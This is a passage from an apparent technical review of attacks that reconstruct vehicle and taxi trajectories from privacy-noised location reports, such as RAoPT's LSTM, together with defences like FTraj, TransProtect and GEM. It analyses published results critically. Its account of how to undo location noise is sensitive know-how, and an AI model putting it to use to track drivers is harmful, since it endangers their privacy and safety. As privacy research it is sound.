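VehiTrack needs a probability for every junction on the map each time the car reports. In 2022, Buchholz and colleagues built a simpler attack, RAoPT (Reconstruction Attack on Protected Trajectories), which gives its LSTM only 33 numbers per report. The network takes noisy coordinates and returns estimates of the true ones. The attacker needs no road map, obfuscation matrix or explicit posterior. The network learns anything it uses about roads or noise from its training examples.

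RAoPT targets published datasets of past trips rather than live reports to a service. The attacker therefore has each trip from start to finish.

### From noisy coordinates to estimated ones

Each report becomes a row of 33 numbers. The first two are the latitude and longitude, written as offsets from a fixed reference point. If that point is at 40° N, 115° E, a report from 39.2° N, 117.34° E becomes (−0.80, 2.34). The attacker then divides the offsets by the largest in the dataset to keep them between −1 and 1. The other 31 numbers encode the time, 24 for the hour and 7 for the day of the week. Each group has a 1 in the matching place and zeros elsewhere. The noise doesn't disguise the time, so the network can learn where taxis tend to be at a given hour.

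A few small layers combine the numbers in each row. A bidirectional LSTM then processes the rows, and the final layers output a latitude and longitude for each moment. These coordinates aren't restricted to a list of junctions, so a predicted position can be off the road, even in a river.

The training loss is the average distance between the estimated and true positions. Unlike VehiTrack's loss, it pushes the network towards the guess with the smallest expected error, which need not be on a road. If a car is equally likely to be at either of two points on parallel streets 200 m apart, a guess halfway between them has an expected error of 100 m, the same as a guess at either point.

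As in VehiTrack, the attacker makes training examples by adding noise to trips with known positions. Once trained, the network takes about 50 milliseconds per trip on one graphics card.

### Two kinds of noise in Beijing

Buchholz and colleagues used two datasets. T-Drive contains a week of records from 10,357 Beijing taxis. GeoLife covers 182 people over three years, including walks, bicycle rides, car journeys and flights. After splitting the records at long gaps, they had 163,006 trajectories from T-Drive and 90,146 from GeoLife. Consecutive positions in a T-Drive trajectory can be up to 11 minutes apart, compared with 20 seconds in GeoLife.

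Buchholz and colleagues disguised the trips in two ways. CNoise adds independent Laplace noise to each coordinate. Sampling Distance and Direction (SDD) builds a path one step at a time, drawing a random distance and direction for each step while keeping the path within reach of its end point. SDD comes from *Publishing trajectories with differential privacy guarantees* (2013), in which Jiang, Shao and colleagues argued that simple noise produces zigzags of little practical use. The original method publishes the start and end points unchanged, but Buchholz and colleagues disguised those too.

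*Frequency-based Randomization for Guaranteeing Differential Privacy in Spatial Trajectories* (2022) also describes twisting shapes and unrealistic paths on road networks as flaws that make the data less useful. RAoPT exploits the same flaws. If real cars rarely zigzag, a network can learn to treat most zigzags as noise and remove them.

Both methods set the amount of noise from the privacy budget ε and a sensitivity, here the farthest a vehicle could travel between two reports. For a taxi driving at 90 km/h for 11 minutes, that is 16.5 km. Buchholz and colleagues also used 16.5 km for GeoLife, for consistency. The same formula with GeoLife's own limits, 100 km/h and 20 seconds, gives less than 0.6 km. Overestimating the sensitivity doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it gave the GeoLife trips about 30 times as much noise as necessary.

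The budget ε in these tests has no unit of distance, because the sensitivity sets the scale. *SoK*, a later review (Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2024), points out that ε also covers only one location. A taxi trip with 100 positions and a stated budget of 1 therefore has a total budget of 100.

### What the reductions leave in metres

The strongest attacker knows the noise method and its settings, and has real trips from the same source as the target. Buchholz and colleagues simulated this attacker by training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the remaining 20%. For every privacy budget up to ε = 1, the attack reduced the average distance from the true taxi positions by at least 87% with CNoise and 68% with SDD. For GeoLife, the reductions were at least 91% with CNoise and 82% with SDD.

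They published no errors in metres, but it is possible to estimate them for CNoise. If the Laplace noise on each coordinate has the usual scale of 16.5 km divided by ε, the average displacement is about 1.62 times that scale. Applying the published reductions gives the following rough errors:

| ε | Estimated displacement | Reduction, taxis | Estimated error left, taxis | Reduction, GeoLife | Estimated error left, GeoLife |
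|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,680 km | 99.7% | 8 km | 99.4% | 16 km |
| 0.1 | 268 km | 98.1% | 5.1 km | 98.2% | 4.8 km |
| 1 | 26.8 km | 87.4% | 3.4 km | 91.3% | 2.3 km |
| 10 | 2.7 km | 65.1% | 0.9 km | 77.7% | 0.6 km |
| 100 | 0.27 km | 29.8% | 0.19 km | 56.5% | 0.12 km |

If CNoise instead splits ε between the two coordinates, all the distances double. The published percentages are also averages over trajectories, so multiplying them by an average displacement gives only approximate distances. The evaluation script in Buchholz's released code for *Reconstruction Attack on Protected Trajectories (RAoPT)* saves the distances, so rerunning the code would give exact figures.

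The attack's most impressive percentages come from tests in which the reports probably gave it almost no information. At ε = 0.01, one report changes the odds between two places 50 km apart, east to west, by at most about 3%. The effects of a hundred reports partly cancel out, so together they would usually change the odds by a factor of less than 2. An attacker who ignored the reports and always guessed the middle of Beijing might therefore do about as well.

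The overlap between areas of activity supports this. After the attack, the areas of the guessed and true taxi trips overlapped by 5.1% on average at ε = 0.01, but by only 3.7% at ε = 1, where the noise was a hundred times weaker. If the overlap came mainly from the reports, weaker noise should have increased it.

For a car using a location service, ε = 100 is the most relevant setting. The estimated displacement is 0.27 km, close to the 0.4 km that planar Laplace noise adds with a privacy parameter of 5 per km. Buchholz and colleagues consider ε = 100 unrealistic because it offers so little privacy, but a ride-hailing platform could hardly work with reports 27 km from the car. At ε = 100, the attack reduced the error for taxis by only 30%, but its estimates were still within about 200 m of the car.

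This is a problem for one of the defences they suggest. They conclude that methods adding less noise are less vulnerable to reconstruction, and recommend adding only as much as sufficient privacy requires. The percentage of the error that an attacker removes does fall as the noise gets weaker, but so does the estimated error that remains. A driver is better hidden when an attacker removes 87% of a 27 km error, leaving about 3.5 km, than when an attacker removes 30% of a 270 m error, leaving about 190 m.

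The choice of sensitivity affects the GeoLife results in the same way. With a sensitivity of 0.56 km, the noise at ε = 1 would have fallen between the levels in the last two rows of the table. The reduction would probably have been between 57% and 78% instead of 91%, and the remaining error a few hundred metres instead of 2.3 km.

SDD is harder to convert into metres. The reduction for taxis was 68.1% at ε = 0.01 and 68.4% at ε = 1, because the method's output barely depends on ε. This is likely due to how it chooses each step, where the probability of picking a candidate with score s is proportional to e^(ε·s/(2Δ)) and Δ is the sensitivity of the score. If the score is minus the error in distance, and both that error and Δ can reach 16.5 km, the worst candidate at ε = 1 is still 61% as likely as the best. The steps are then close to random, and most of the useful information is probably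 in the start and end of the path. The attack increased the average overlap between the published and true areas of activity from about 2.5% to 7%, which is still very little.

### What the network may have learned

Buchholz and colleagues suggest that the attack did better on GeoLife because the dataset's variety made the network more robust. Another possible explanation is that GeoLife's reports are denser. If someone sends 100 reports from an area that is small compared with the noise, the average of those reports will be about 89% closer to the person's true location than a typical single report, because independent errors cancel. RAoPT's reduction at ε = 1 was 91%. The comparison is rough because real trips vary in length and cover some distance, but simple averaging could account for much of the result.

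The GeoLife test may also have favoured the attacker, because the dataset has about 495 trajectories per person and Buchholz and colleagues don't mention splitting it by person. If they split it by trajectory, nearly everyone in the test set would also have trips in the training set, often perhaps along the same route to work. The problem would be smaller but still present in T-Drive, which has about 16 trajectories per taxi.

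The tests didn't include a fixed guess, a moving average or an HMM as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the LSTM contributes.

### When the training data don't match

Buchholz and colleagues also tested attackers who know less. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the noise method and its settings but has to train on a different dataset. An attacker with no knowledge also has to guess the method and the budget. On the taxi data, the team also tested cases where only the budget or only the method was wrong.

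The last column below shows the share of the error that remained, divided by the share that remained after matched training. A value of 2 means the mismatch doubled the remaining error.

| Training data | Target data | Reduction | Reduction with matched training | Remaining error compared with matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, CNoise, ε = 1 | Taxis, CNoise, ε = 10 | 24% | 65% | 2.2 times |
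| Taxis, CNoise, ε = 10 | Taxis, CNoise, ε = 1 | 73% | 87% | 2.2 times |
| Taxis, CNoise, ε = 1 | Taxis, SDD, ε = 1 | 28% | 68% | 2.3 times |
| Taxis, SDD, ε = 1 | Taxis, CNoise, ε = 1 | 53% | 87% | 3.7 times |
| GeoLife, SDD, ε = 0.1 | Taxis, SDD, ε = 0.1 | 61% | 68% | 1.2 times |
| Taxis, SDD, ε = 0.1 | GeoLife, SDD, ε = 0.1 | 40% | 84% | 3.7 times |
| GeoLife, CNoise, ε = 10 | Taxis, CNoise, ε = 10 | 48% | 65% | 1.5 times |
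| Taxis, CNoise, ε = 10 | GeoLife, CNoise, ε = 10 | −61% | 78% | 7.2 times |
| Taxis, CNoise, ε = 1 | GeoLife, SDD, ε = 0.1 | −14% | 84% | 7.0 times |
| GeoLife, SDD, ε = 0.1 | Taxis, CNoise, ε = 1 | 50% | 87% | 4.0 times |
| Taxis, SDD, ε = 1 | GeoLife, CNoise, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 98% | 19 times |
| GeoLife, CNoise, ε = 0.1 | Taxis, SDD, ε = 1 | 23% | 68% | 2.4 times |

A network trained on GeoLife worked nearly as well on SDD-protected taxi trips from T-Drive as one trained on T-Drive. Training on T-Drive and testing on GeoLife was much less successful. Buchholz and colleagues point out that GeoLife includes journeys resembling taxi trips, whereas T-Drive contains no walks or flights. The network trained and tested on GeoLife may also have benefited from having the same people in its training and test sets.

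The negative figures mean the attack moved the positions further from the truth. Buchholz and colleagues couldn't explain the −61%. The time between reports may have contributed, since a network trained on taxi positions several minutes apart may predict large movements, while GeoLife positions are only seconds apart.

The last four rows show the attacker with no knowledge. The largest reduction in error, 66%, would still leave the guesses some 90 km from the truth, because by the earlier estimate the noise had moved the reports by about 268 km. The 50% reduction leaves about 13 km, which is also too far off to help anyone find a car. Against SDD, the same attacker reduced the error by 23% in one test and increased it in the other.

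Buchholz and colleagues conclude from these tests that an attacker who doesn't know the noise level should train on lighter noise than the target's. But training on noise that was too light or too heavy increased the remaining error by a factor of 2.2 in both cases, compared with training on the target's noise level. The first two rows seem to support the conclusion, since the reduction is 73% when the training noise is too light and only 24% when it is too heavy. However, the target data also differ between these rows, and a high percentage reduction is easier to achieve when the target's noise is heavier.

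Even the attacker with "no knowledge" had real trips from the target's city, because both datasets centre on Beijing. None of the tests trained the attack in one city and used it in another. RAoPT doesn't need a map, but it can still learn where people in Beijing usually go, and those patterns would be wrong for Rome. Its practical advantage over VehiTrack is that the attacker doesn't have to build a network of junctions for each city.

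### A test on lighter disguises

In their 2024 review, Buchholz and colleagues ran RAoPT on the output of LSTM-TrajGAN, a neural network that turns real trajectories into synthetic ones. LSTM-TrajGAN moves positions much less than CNoise does at ordinary privacy budgets. On a version of GeoLife limited to Beijing, the attack reduced the average distance from the original trips by 35%, or by 33% when the data contained only positions and no times. On check-ins at restaurants and other places in New York, the reduction was 25%.

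In separate runs in the same review, the distances before an attack averaged 492 m for GeoLife, 230 m without times, and 838 m for New York. Together, the two sets of results suggest remaining errors of about 320 m, 153 m and 629 m. These figures are approximate, and none of the data came specifically from cars. As with the CNoise estimates, the percentage reductions are modest, but the attacker ends up within a few hundred metres of the true position.

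The team trained RAoPT on two-thirds of the synthetic trips, each paired with its original. A thief or stalker would have to obtain such pairs, and the review does not test how well the attack works without them.

### Recovering several trajectories at once

iTracker is an earlier attack on the same kind of data, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Structured Sparsity Model Based Trajectory Tracking Using Private Location Data Release*. It recovers several trajectories together instead of one at a time. The idea is that each traveller visits only a few of the places on a map, so a table of travellers and places would be mostly empty. In a structured sparsity model, the filled entries also tend to form patterns, for instance because many people use the same roads. iTracker looks for trajectories that fit both the noisy data and these patterns.

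Shao and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier recovery methods on two real datasets, and they prove that its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data. An attack of this kind could combine hundreds of noisy trips along the same motorway, which together may reveal the road more clearly than any single trip does. RAoPT reconstructs each target trip separately, so it can learn about such a road only from its training trips.

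It is unclear whether iTracker or RAoPT is more accurate, because Buchholz and colleagues couldn't get enough detail from iTracker's developers to reproduce it. They note that iTracker was tested only on Laplace noise with ε between 0.1 and 0.9, where RAoPT's reductions exceeded 87%. That figure doesn't show which attack is more accurate, since the baselines and datasets may differ.

### Could models that clean GPS data be used instead?

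Most software that improves noisy trajectories isn't designed for attacks. It includes map-matching programs, denoising models, which smooth out errors, and trajectory-recovery models, which fill in positions that a device failed to record. Transformers, diffusion models and language models can all perform such tasks. Good results on these tasks don't show that a model can defeat noise added deliberately to protect privacy.

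The main difference between privacy noise and satellite error is size. Satellite errors are often a few metres, or tens of metres between tall buildings, so a map-matching program can save time by considering only roads close to each reported position. With planar Laplace noise at ε = 5 per km, a program that considered only roads within 50 m would leave out the correct road for about 84% of reports, assuming the road is straight.

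An attacker could widen the search, but would also have to change how the program weighs distance. Otherwise, the program would treat the reported locations as much more accurate than they are. The map-matching attack by Mendes and colleagues recovered parts of taxi routes from data obscured with planar Laplace noise, but the lightest noise they used was similar in size to ordinary satellite positioning error.

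Privacy noise is in one respect easier to remove than ordinary GPS error. A tall building can push a series of GPS readings in the same direction, so averaging them doesn't help much. A privacy method that draws fresh noise for each report doesn't create this shared bias. The attacker also often knows the exact noise formula and can use it to make as many training examples as they like.

A trajectory-recovery model built for missing data normally starts from a few accurate positions and works out the route between them, but an attacker has none. Such a model might be more useful after another attack has estimated the true position behind each reported one, because it could then fill in the streets between the estimates. Errors in the estimates would carry over into the route.

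In RAoPT's tests, training with noise ten times too strong or too weak more than doubled the remaining error, which suggests that a GPS-cleaning model would work poorly without retraining. Privacy noise of 0.4 km is about 40 times as large as a satellite error of 10 m, and training a network to correct 10 m errors did not require it to learn larger corrections. Retraining should help, and the attacker could do it the same way as for RAoPT.

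Diffusion models might avoid some of that retraining. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* that these models learn by gradually adding noise to real data and then reversing the process step by step. That noise is part of the training and is unrelated to a privacy budget. A model trained this way learns what real trips look like. An attacker could use this knowledge as a prior and, in principle, combine it with the formula for whatever privacy noise the service uses, instead of training a new network for each method or budget.

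A language model could supply a different kind of prior. It might predict that a car stopping at a school at 8:30 a.m. is likely to leave within minutes, even if the traffic records contain few such stops. This would help most when reports are far apart or the driver does something unusual. For a taxi that reports every twenty seconds, the road layout and neighbouring reports probably contain most of what the attacker needs.

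No architecture can outperform the best possible Bayesian attacker, so a transformer could improve on an LSTM only where the LSTM falls short of that limit. The small gap between VehiTrack and the HMM in Rome under Laplace noise may mean that both were close to the limit, or that they shared the same weakness.

Diffusion and language models appear in the recent privacy literature mainly as ways to produce synthetic trips. Cui and colleagues discuss both for that purpose, and give RAoPT and iTracker as examples of attacks on trajectories protected by differential privacy. Bouras and colleagues name the same two reconstruction attacks as tools for testing privacy, but few developers of trajectory generators seem to use them. Of the four generators with any privacy test in Bouras and colleagues' table, only LSTM-TrajGAN has a result for RAoPT, and none has one for iTracker.

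## Defences tested against these attacks

Adding fresh noise to every location report helps a sequence attack because the errors partly cancel out and the reported positions often form a route that no car could have driven. Most defences designed for vehicles try to remove at least one of these advantages.

### Reporting the position of an invented car

FTraj is Qiu and colleagues' defence against their own HMM attack. The vehicle picks a starting point with an ordinary obfuscation matrix and simulates fake trajectories from there. At each time step, it extends every fake trajectory to the places that traffic reaches next in recorded data. It drops any place that would make the estimated travel distance wrong by more than a set limit (1 km in the main test), then keeps up to 100 trajectories with the best balance of privacy and utility.

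For each report, the vehicle lists its own current position and those of the fake cars, then draws one at random to send. A small linear program sets the probabilities by applying the geo-indistinguishability condition to the listed positions. The next pool of fake trajectories starts from the reported position.

The reports therefore tend to form a route that a real car could have driven. The errors also last longer. If the invented car is 300 m east of the real one, it will probably still be to the east at the next report, so averaging the reports helps the attacker less.

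On the 42 Shenzhen taxi traces, the HMM attack's error was about 6.6 times as high with FTraj as with Laplace noise or noise optimised by a linear program. The error in estimated travel distance was 29% lower than with Laplace noise and 9% higher than with the optimised noise, so the extra privacy did little to reduce the accuracy of distance estimates. But the graph of the attack's errors under FTraj ends at 0.2 km, so the attack still placed the taxis to within 200 m. Its average error with the other two kinds of noise can't have been more than about 30 m.

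Taxis that reported more often were somewhat easier to locate with the two ordinary kinds of noise (the correlation between error and number of reports was about −0.25). With FTraj the correlation was only −0.03, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that frequent reporting doesn't weaken FTraj's protection.

That conclusion may hold only for the attack they used. In their HMM, each report depends only on the car's current position, but FTraj builds each report on the previous one. They do not describe a version of the attack that accounts for this. An attacker who knew the method could also use the 1 km limit, because each report rules out any true position that would put the travel estimate off by more than 1 km. Shokri reports in *Synthesizing Plausible Privacy-Preserving Location Traces* that inference attacks easily break earlier, ad hoc methods of generating fake positions.

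### TransProtect

Yadav and colleagues designed TransProtect to stop VehiTrack from ruling out junctions. A transformer reads the car's true trajectory so far and gives each junction a score h for how likely the car is to be there next. The program then adds a bonus for junctions that would do little harm to the service:

score = h + α/Δc

Here Δc is the expected error in travel distance if the vehicle reports that junction, and α sets the weight given to this error. The K junctions with the highest scores become the candidates, and the vehicle restricts its Laplace or optimised noise to them. VehiTrack's first phase could then rule out only about 1.5% of the locations within the range of the noise, compared with more than 80% before.

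The table gives the results for Laplace noise in kilometres, averaged over the three privacy budgets.

| | Rome, without | Rome, with TransProtect | San Francisco, without | San Francisco, with TransProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of single-report Bayes | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Error of phase 1 alone | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Error of the HMM | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Error of VehiTrack | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
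| Utility loss | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

At the individual budgets, VehiTrack's error rose from about 0.22 km to 0.31–0.39 km, and the HMM's rose to 0.64–0.71 km. The LSTM's advantage over the HMM was largest at these budgets, growing in Rome from 0.04 km to 0.37 km.

In Rome, the HMM did slightly worse than the attack that ignores the sequence, which suggests that it was still using the probabilities of the old noise. An HMM with probabilities that matched the new noise might have kept some of its advantage.

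TransProtect added less protection to the optimised noise. VehiTrack's error rose from 0.20 km to 0.27 km in Rome and to 0.25 km in San Francisco. Utility loss rose from 0.43 km to 0.48 km in Rome but apparently fell from 0.44 km to 0.42 km in San Francisco.

The reported fall in utility loss in San Francisco is probably a mistake. The attack errors given for the city match Yadav and colleagues' separate results for ten candidates, but the utility losses match those for five. With ten candidates the utility loss was 0.50 km, so TransProtect made the service worse there too. Their stated average for San Francisco, a 66% increase in VehiTrack's error, covers only Laplace noise. Including the optimised noise lowers it to about 45%.

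Adding candidates is an expensive way to gain more privacy. These are the results for Rome at ε = 5, in kilometres:

| Candidates | VehiTrack's error, Laplace | Utility loss, Laplace | VehiTrack's error, linear program | Utility loss, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
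| 25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.38 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 25 with Laplace noise adds 0.40 km of utility loss and 0.12 km of privacy. With the optimised noise, the same increase adds almost 1 km of utility loss and 0.05 km of privacy.

### Would a retrained attack do better?

Yadav and colleagues don't say whether they retrained VehiTrack's LSTM on trips protected by TransProtect. If they did, the LSTM was trained on the new noise and the HMM apparently was not, so the gap between their results shows little about which method is better. If they didn't, the errors of 0.31 to 0.39 km come from an attack that was not adapted to TransProtect.

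This kind of mismatch could account for TransProtect's whole effect. When Buchholz and colleagues trained their LSTM attack on one noise method and used it on another, the remaining error was 2.3 to 3.7 times as large as with matched training. TransProtect raised VehiTrack's error by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it means that the published increase can't be taken as the protection a driver would have against a prepared attacker.

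Retraining the attack against TransProtect would not be difficult, because every participating vehicle downloads the model and an attacker can get it too. The attacker could run recorded trips through it to produce training examples, as VehiTrack already does with an ordinary obfuscation matrix. The first phase would need changes, because the probability of a report depends on the car's route so far instead of coming from a fixed table. The attacker could estimate those probabilities by running the defence many times, or skip the first phase and train a network directly on the reports. An HMM could use the same estimates in place of the old matrix. The attack could also be retrained against FTraj, since FTraj runs on traffic records that the attacker is assumed to have.

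Either defence might still do well in such a test, because errors that persist from one report to the next remove information that no amount of training can recover. But nobody seems to have published the test for either one.

### Candidate lists and the formal guarantee

Choosing candidates from the true trajectory also undermines geo-indistinguishability, because an attacker can then use some reports to rule out some possible true locations. If a car on the five-junction road can report only its own junction or an adjacent one, an attacker who sees a report of A knows that the car isn't at C, D or E.

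FTraj's linear program doesn't solve the problem, because it only ensures that two places on the same list would produce similar reports, and cars at those two places would usually have drawn up different lists. TransProtect has the same weakness, and in its linear-program version the vehicle sends the candidate list to the server, which computes the matrix. An attacker who breached the server and obtained both the lists and the reports would have five or ten junctions to choose from for each report, all selected partly because they are good substitutes for the true one.

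Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *On the differential privacy of dynamic location obfuscation with personalized error bounds*, found this kind of error in PIVE, a defence that Yu, Liu and Pu published in 2017. PIVE searches around the true location for a small set of places varied enough to keep the attacker's expected error above a minimum the user chooses. It then scales the noise to the diameter of that set.

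The proof of PIVE's guarantee assumes that all the places in a set use the same noise scale. Zhang and colleagues ran the method on 50 regions of Beijing and showed that this assumption is false. The set for region 5 consisted of regions 5 and 6 and was 2 km across, but a user in region 6 got a different set, 1 km across, and therefore a different noise scale. In 12% of cases, the attacker's expected error was also lower than the minimum that PIVE promises.

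Their repair requires the method to fix all the probabilities before using the true location, and to use the same noise scale for all places that share a set. *DPIVE* (2021) meets both requirements by dividing the map into separate regions in advance. TransProtect can't easily do the same, because its candidates depend on the route.

Chen and colleagues, from the group behind TransProtect, have since found a way to use the route without giving up a formal guarantee. They treat the current location and the recent route together as the secret, and measure the distance between two such secrets as

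d(x, x′) + Σ w·d(v, v′)

where x and x′ are the current locations, v and v′ are earlier positions on the two routes, and each weight w sets how much an earlier position counts. A linear program then finds the noise with the lowest utility loss, given that nearby secrets must produce any report with similar probabilities.

Service improves because reports can reveal something about the route. Suppose two cars are both at C, but one came from B and the other from D. Ordinary noise uses the same row of the matrix for both, so the report doesn't help an attacker tell them apart. With a weight of 0.5, the two secrets are 0.5 × 400 m = 200 m apart, and at the budget of the five-junction example a report may change the odds between the two directions by a factor of up to 2. In exchange, utility loss fell by at least 15.6% in Rome and 4.9% in Porto compared with other methods. Chen and colleagues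 didn't measure how well a sequence attack would work against this defence.

### Noise that follows the roads

*Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* puts the road network into the noise itself. Its Graph-Exponential Mechanism (GEM) reports place o from true place v with a probability proportional to

e^(−(ε/2)·d(v,o))

where d is the shortest distance by road. The exponent contains only half of ε because moving the true position changes both the weight of each report and the total that the weights are divided by, and each can use up half of the budget.

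This rule is cautious, changing the odds between neighbouring junctions on the five-junction road by at most a factor of 1.64, although the budget allows 2. It displaces a car at B by 213 m on average, compared with 183 m for the matrix used so far. But it works on any road network without special treatment of the ends, and its reports always fall on a road. *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* finds that it is better for road-based services than planar Laplace noise moved to the nearest point on the network.

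Limiting reported locations to roads does not stop a sequence attack, however. The attacks worked in the Shenzhen, Rome and San Francisco experiments even though the undefended reports were already limited to junctions or road segments, and the optimised noise in Shenzhen used road distance. GEM draws each report independently, so it can place a car at A and then, twenty seconds later, at E. Both are real junctions, but the attacker knows that the car didn't drive from one to the other.

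### More noise for predictable drivers

Santos and colleagues built two defences on GEM, which both adjust the noise according to how predictable a person's movements are. Both start with an LSTM that predicts the next five positions. The LSTM makes each prediction 50 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the spread of the results gives a predictability score p between 0 and 1.

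The first defence, GEM-AE, adds more noise when the next position is easy to predict:

ε = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min)·e^(−2p)

In the tests, ε_min was half the nominal budget and ε_max was twice the nominal budget. The formula is less strict than this range suggests, because even a perfectly predictable position gets 0.70 times the nominal budget. A position of median predictability gets 1.05 times the nominal budget, so it receives slightly less noise than it would under a fixed budget. The least predictable positions get almost twice the nominal budget.

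The second, GEM-PA, is designed to avoid sending many noisy versions of nearly the same position. If the five predicted positions are close together, it finds their centre, adds noise once and reports the result five times. An attacker gains nothing by averaging the five reports, because they all contain the same error. In the tests, the predicted positions had to be no more than 20 m apart on average, with 30 seconds between them. That limit corresponds to a speed of 2.4 km/h, so for vehicles the defence would mostly apply to parked cars and traffic jams. Parked cars need it most, but a moving car would get little more protection than ordinary GEM provides.

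Santos and colleagues tested both on GeoLife traces from Beijing. At the strictest budget, the attack's median error under GEM-PA was about 200 m, twice as high as under an older method that groups nearby positions without predicting them, but GEM-PA also moved the reported positions much further from the true ones. At the loosest budget, the privacy gain disappeared. GEM-PA then displaced positions clearly more than a simpler version that used predictions but ignored the roads, with no real advantage against the attack.

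GEM-AE gave more privacy but also more displacement than two methods that adapt the noise to speed or to past reports. GEM-AE and a method that predicts movement with an HMM had about the same attack errors at most budgets. The only sizeable difference was at the second-loosest budget, where GEM-AE did better.

All these errors come from a single-report attack, and Santos and colleagues leave attacks on whole trajectories to future work. Testing only this attack probably overstates how well GEM-AE would protect a complete drive. It may understate the benefit of GEM-PA, which repeats reports to limit the new evidence available to a sequence attack, because a single-report attack does not use that evidence.

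Min and colleagues adapt the noise to each place's sensitivity, which they calculate from how long and how often the driver stays there and from the type of place, with a park scoring 1 and a hospital 4. More sensitive places get a smaller share of the privacy budget and therefore more noise. The mechanism discards places where the driver is unlikely to be, given the previous reports, and uses PIVE's rule to search for a protective set. It then draws the location to report, favouring places near the true one.

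The test used a Bayesian attacker who knew the driver's transition probabilities. One moment into the trip, the attacker's expected error was higher under the defence than under PIVE for 98% of possible locations, and at the next moment for 72%. For the same level of privacy on Beijing taxi data, the reported positions were 2.3% closer to the true ones than with PIVE and 7.6% closer than with Xiao and Xiong's method. Differences this small mean little because the simulation used a single randomly chosen trace file. The defence and the attacker also took their transition probabilities from that file, so the defence was built with the exact probabilities the attacker used.

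The formal claim is even weaker, because the proof uses one diameter and one budget for every place in a set. The mechanism searches for a set around each place separately, as PIVE does, and deliberately gives places different budgets. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore seems to apply here too.

Another problem is that the mechanism's formula for sharing out the budget, as printed, gives each neighbour of a sensitive place a larger budget than the place itself. With four neighbours at equal distances, each gets four times the place's budget, or sixteen times in total, but the proof requires the total to stay within the original budget. The fraction may be upside down, since inverting it would make the shares add up correctly. Even then, a car that reports ten times from the same place would use that place's budget ten times.

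### Publishing synthetic trips

A data owner who wants to share trips for research can train a model on the real trips and publish synthetic ones, as an alternative to the noisy datasets that RAoPT attacks. Synthetic trips don't help a driver who needs directions or a taxi passenger, because the service has to know where that car is.

Bouras and colleagues tested whether an attacker with full access to four such models could identify the trips used to train them. Two were generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates trips and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator has partly memorised its training trips, it will rate them as more likely to be real than other genuine trips. The other two were diffusion models, which show memorisation by removing noise unusually well from training trips.

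The score is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training trip above one outside the training data, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Type | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSim | Adversarial | GeoLife | 0.70 |
| LSTM-TrajGAN | Adversarial | New York check-ins | 0.50 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | Chengdu taxis | 0.50 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | Chengdu taxis | 0.49 |

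MoveSim clearly leaks whether a trip was in its training data, with a score of 0.70 for a single trip. The risk is greater for regular drivers, who contribute many trips. If the scores for different trips were independent and normally distributed, an attacker with ten trips from one driver could tell whether they were all in the training data with a score of about 0.95.

The other three results are no different from guessing, but this doesn't make the models safe. RAoPT, for example, moved LSTM-TrajGAN's synthetic trips closer to the originals. Each synthetic trip has a real counterpart, so an attacker can try to reverse the change without knowing whether the model has memorised anything. The membership test doesn't measure this risk. It also doesn't measure utility, so it can't show how much utility, if any, the three models lost to get their scores.

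Training with differential privacy would limit memorisation, but the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. The standard method protects one trip at a time, which may do little for someone who makes the same journey every weekday. Protecting everything a person contributed takes much more noise. Bouras and colleagues warn that some published trajectory methods rest on flawed proofs, so their claimed guarantees don't hold.

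### Reporting less often, or not at all

All these defences assume that the car keeps reporting. If it reports every two minutes instead of every 20 seconds, a 40-report journey produces only about seven reports. With the five-junction noise, that cuts the total privacy budget from 139 to about 24 per km. Reporting less often needs no traffic model, and an attacker can't undo the reduction by retraining.

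Tests by Mendes and colleagues suggest that reporting locations less often protects a vehicle's locations between reports more than the reported locations themselves. The service also has to work with older information. At 30 km/h a car travels 1 km in two minutes, which is a larger error than TransProtect causes at any setting with Laplace noise. This may be worse than noise for a platform looking for the nearest driver, but it may not matter at all for a traffic survey or an insurer that only needs the distance driven.

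A car that sends nothing gives the attacker no new information. A navigation app with a stored map can calculate the route on the phone without sending the car's location, and a ride-hailing driver who is off duty has no reason to report to the platform. A driver can also stop reporting near home, but the place where the reports stop is a clue to where home is. If the silent zone is a circle centred on the house, a few trips from different directions will be enough to find the centre.

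## Evidence from real vehicle data, and the risk of surveillance

It is unclear whether any vehicle service protects its customers with geo-indistinguishable noise. Santos and colleagues write that obfuscation is widely adopted in practice, but they mean location services in general, and their use of the term includes sending decoy positions as well as adding noise. In all the attacks on noisy trajectories in the earlier sections, the researchers themselves added the noise to recorded trips. These experiments show what an attacker could do to a service that used such noise, but they don't document an attack on a service in operation.

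The protections vehicle services are known to use are simpler. Some services change a vehicle's identifier from time to time, some publish less precise coordinates or leave out vehicles that are in use, and some insurers record a car's speed instead of its position. Researchers have tested several of these protections on data from real services, or on data simulated to match a real standard.

### Scooter trips recovered from public feeds

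Companies that rent out electric scooters and bicycles publish the positions of available vehicles so that navigation apps can show them. Many follow the General Bikeshare Feed Specification (GBFS), under which they give a vehicle a new random identifier after each trip and leave out vehicles in use. The specification doesn't call for adding noise to the coordinates, which can have six decimal places, a precision of about 11 cm.

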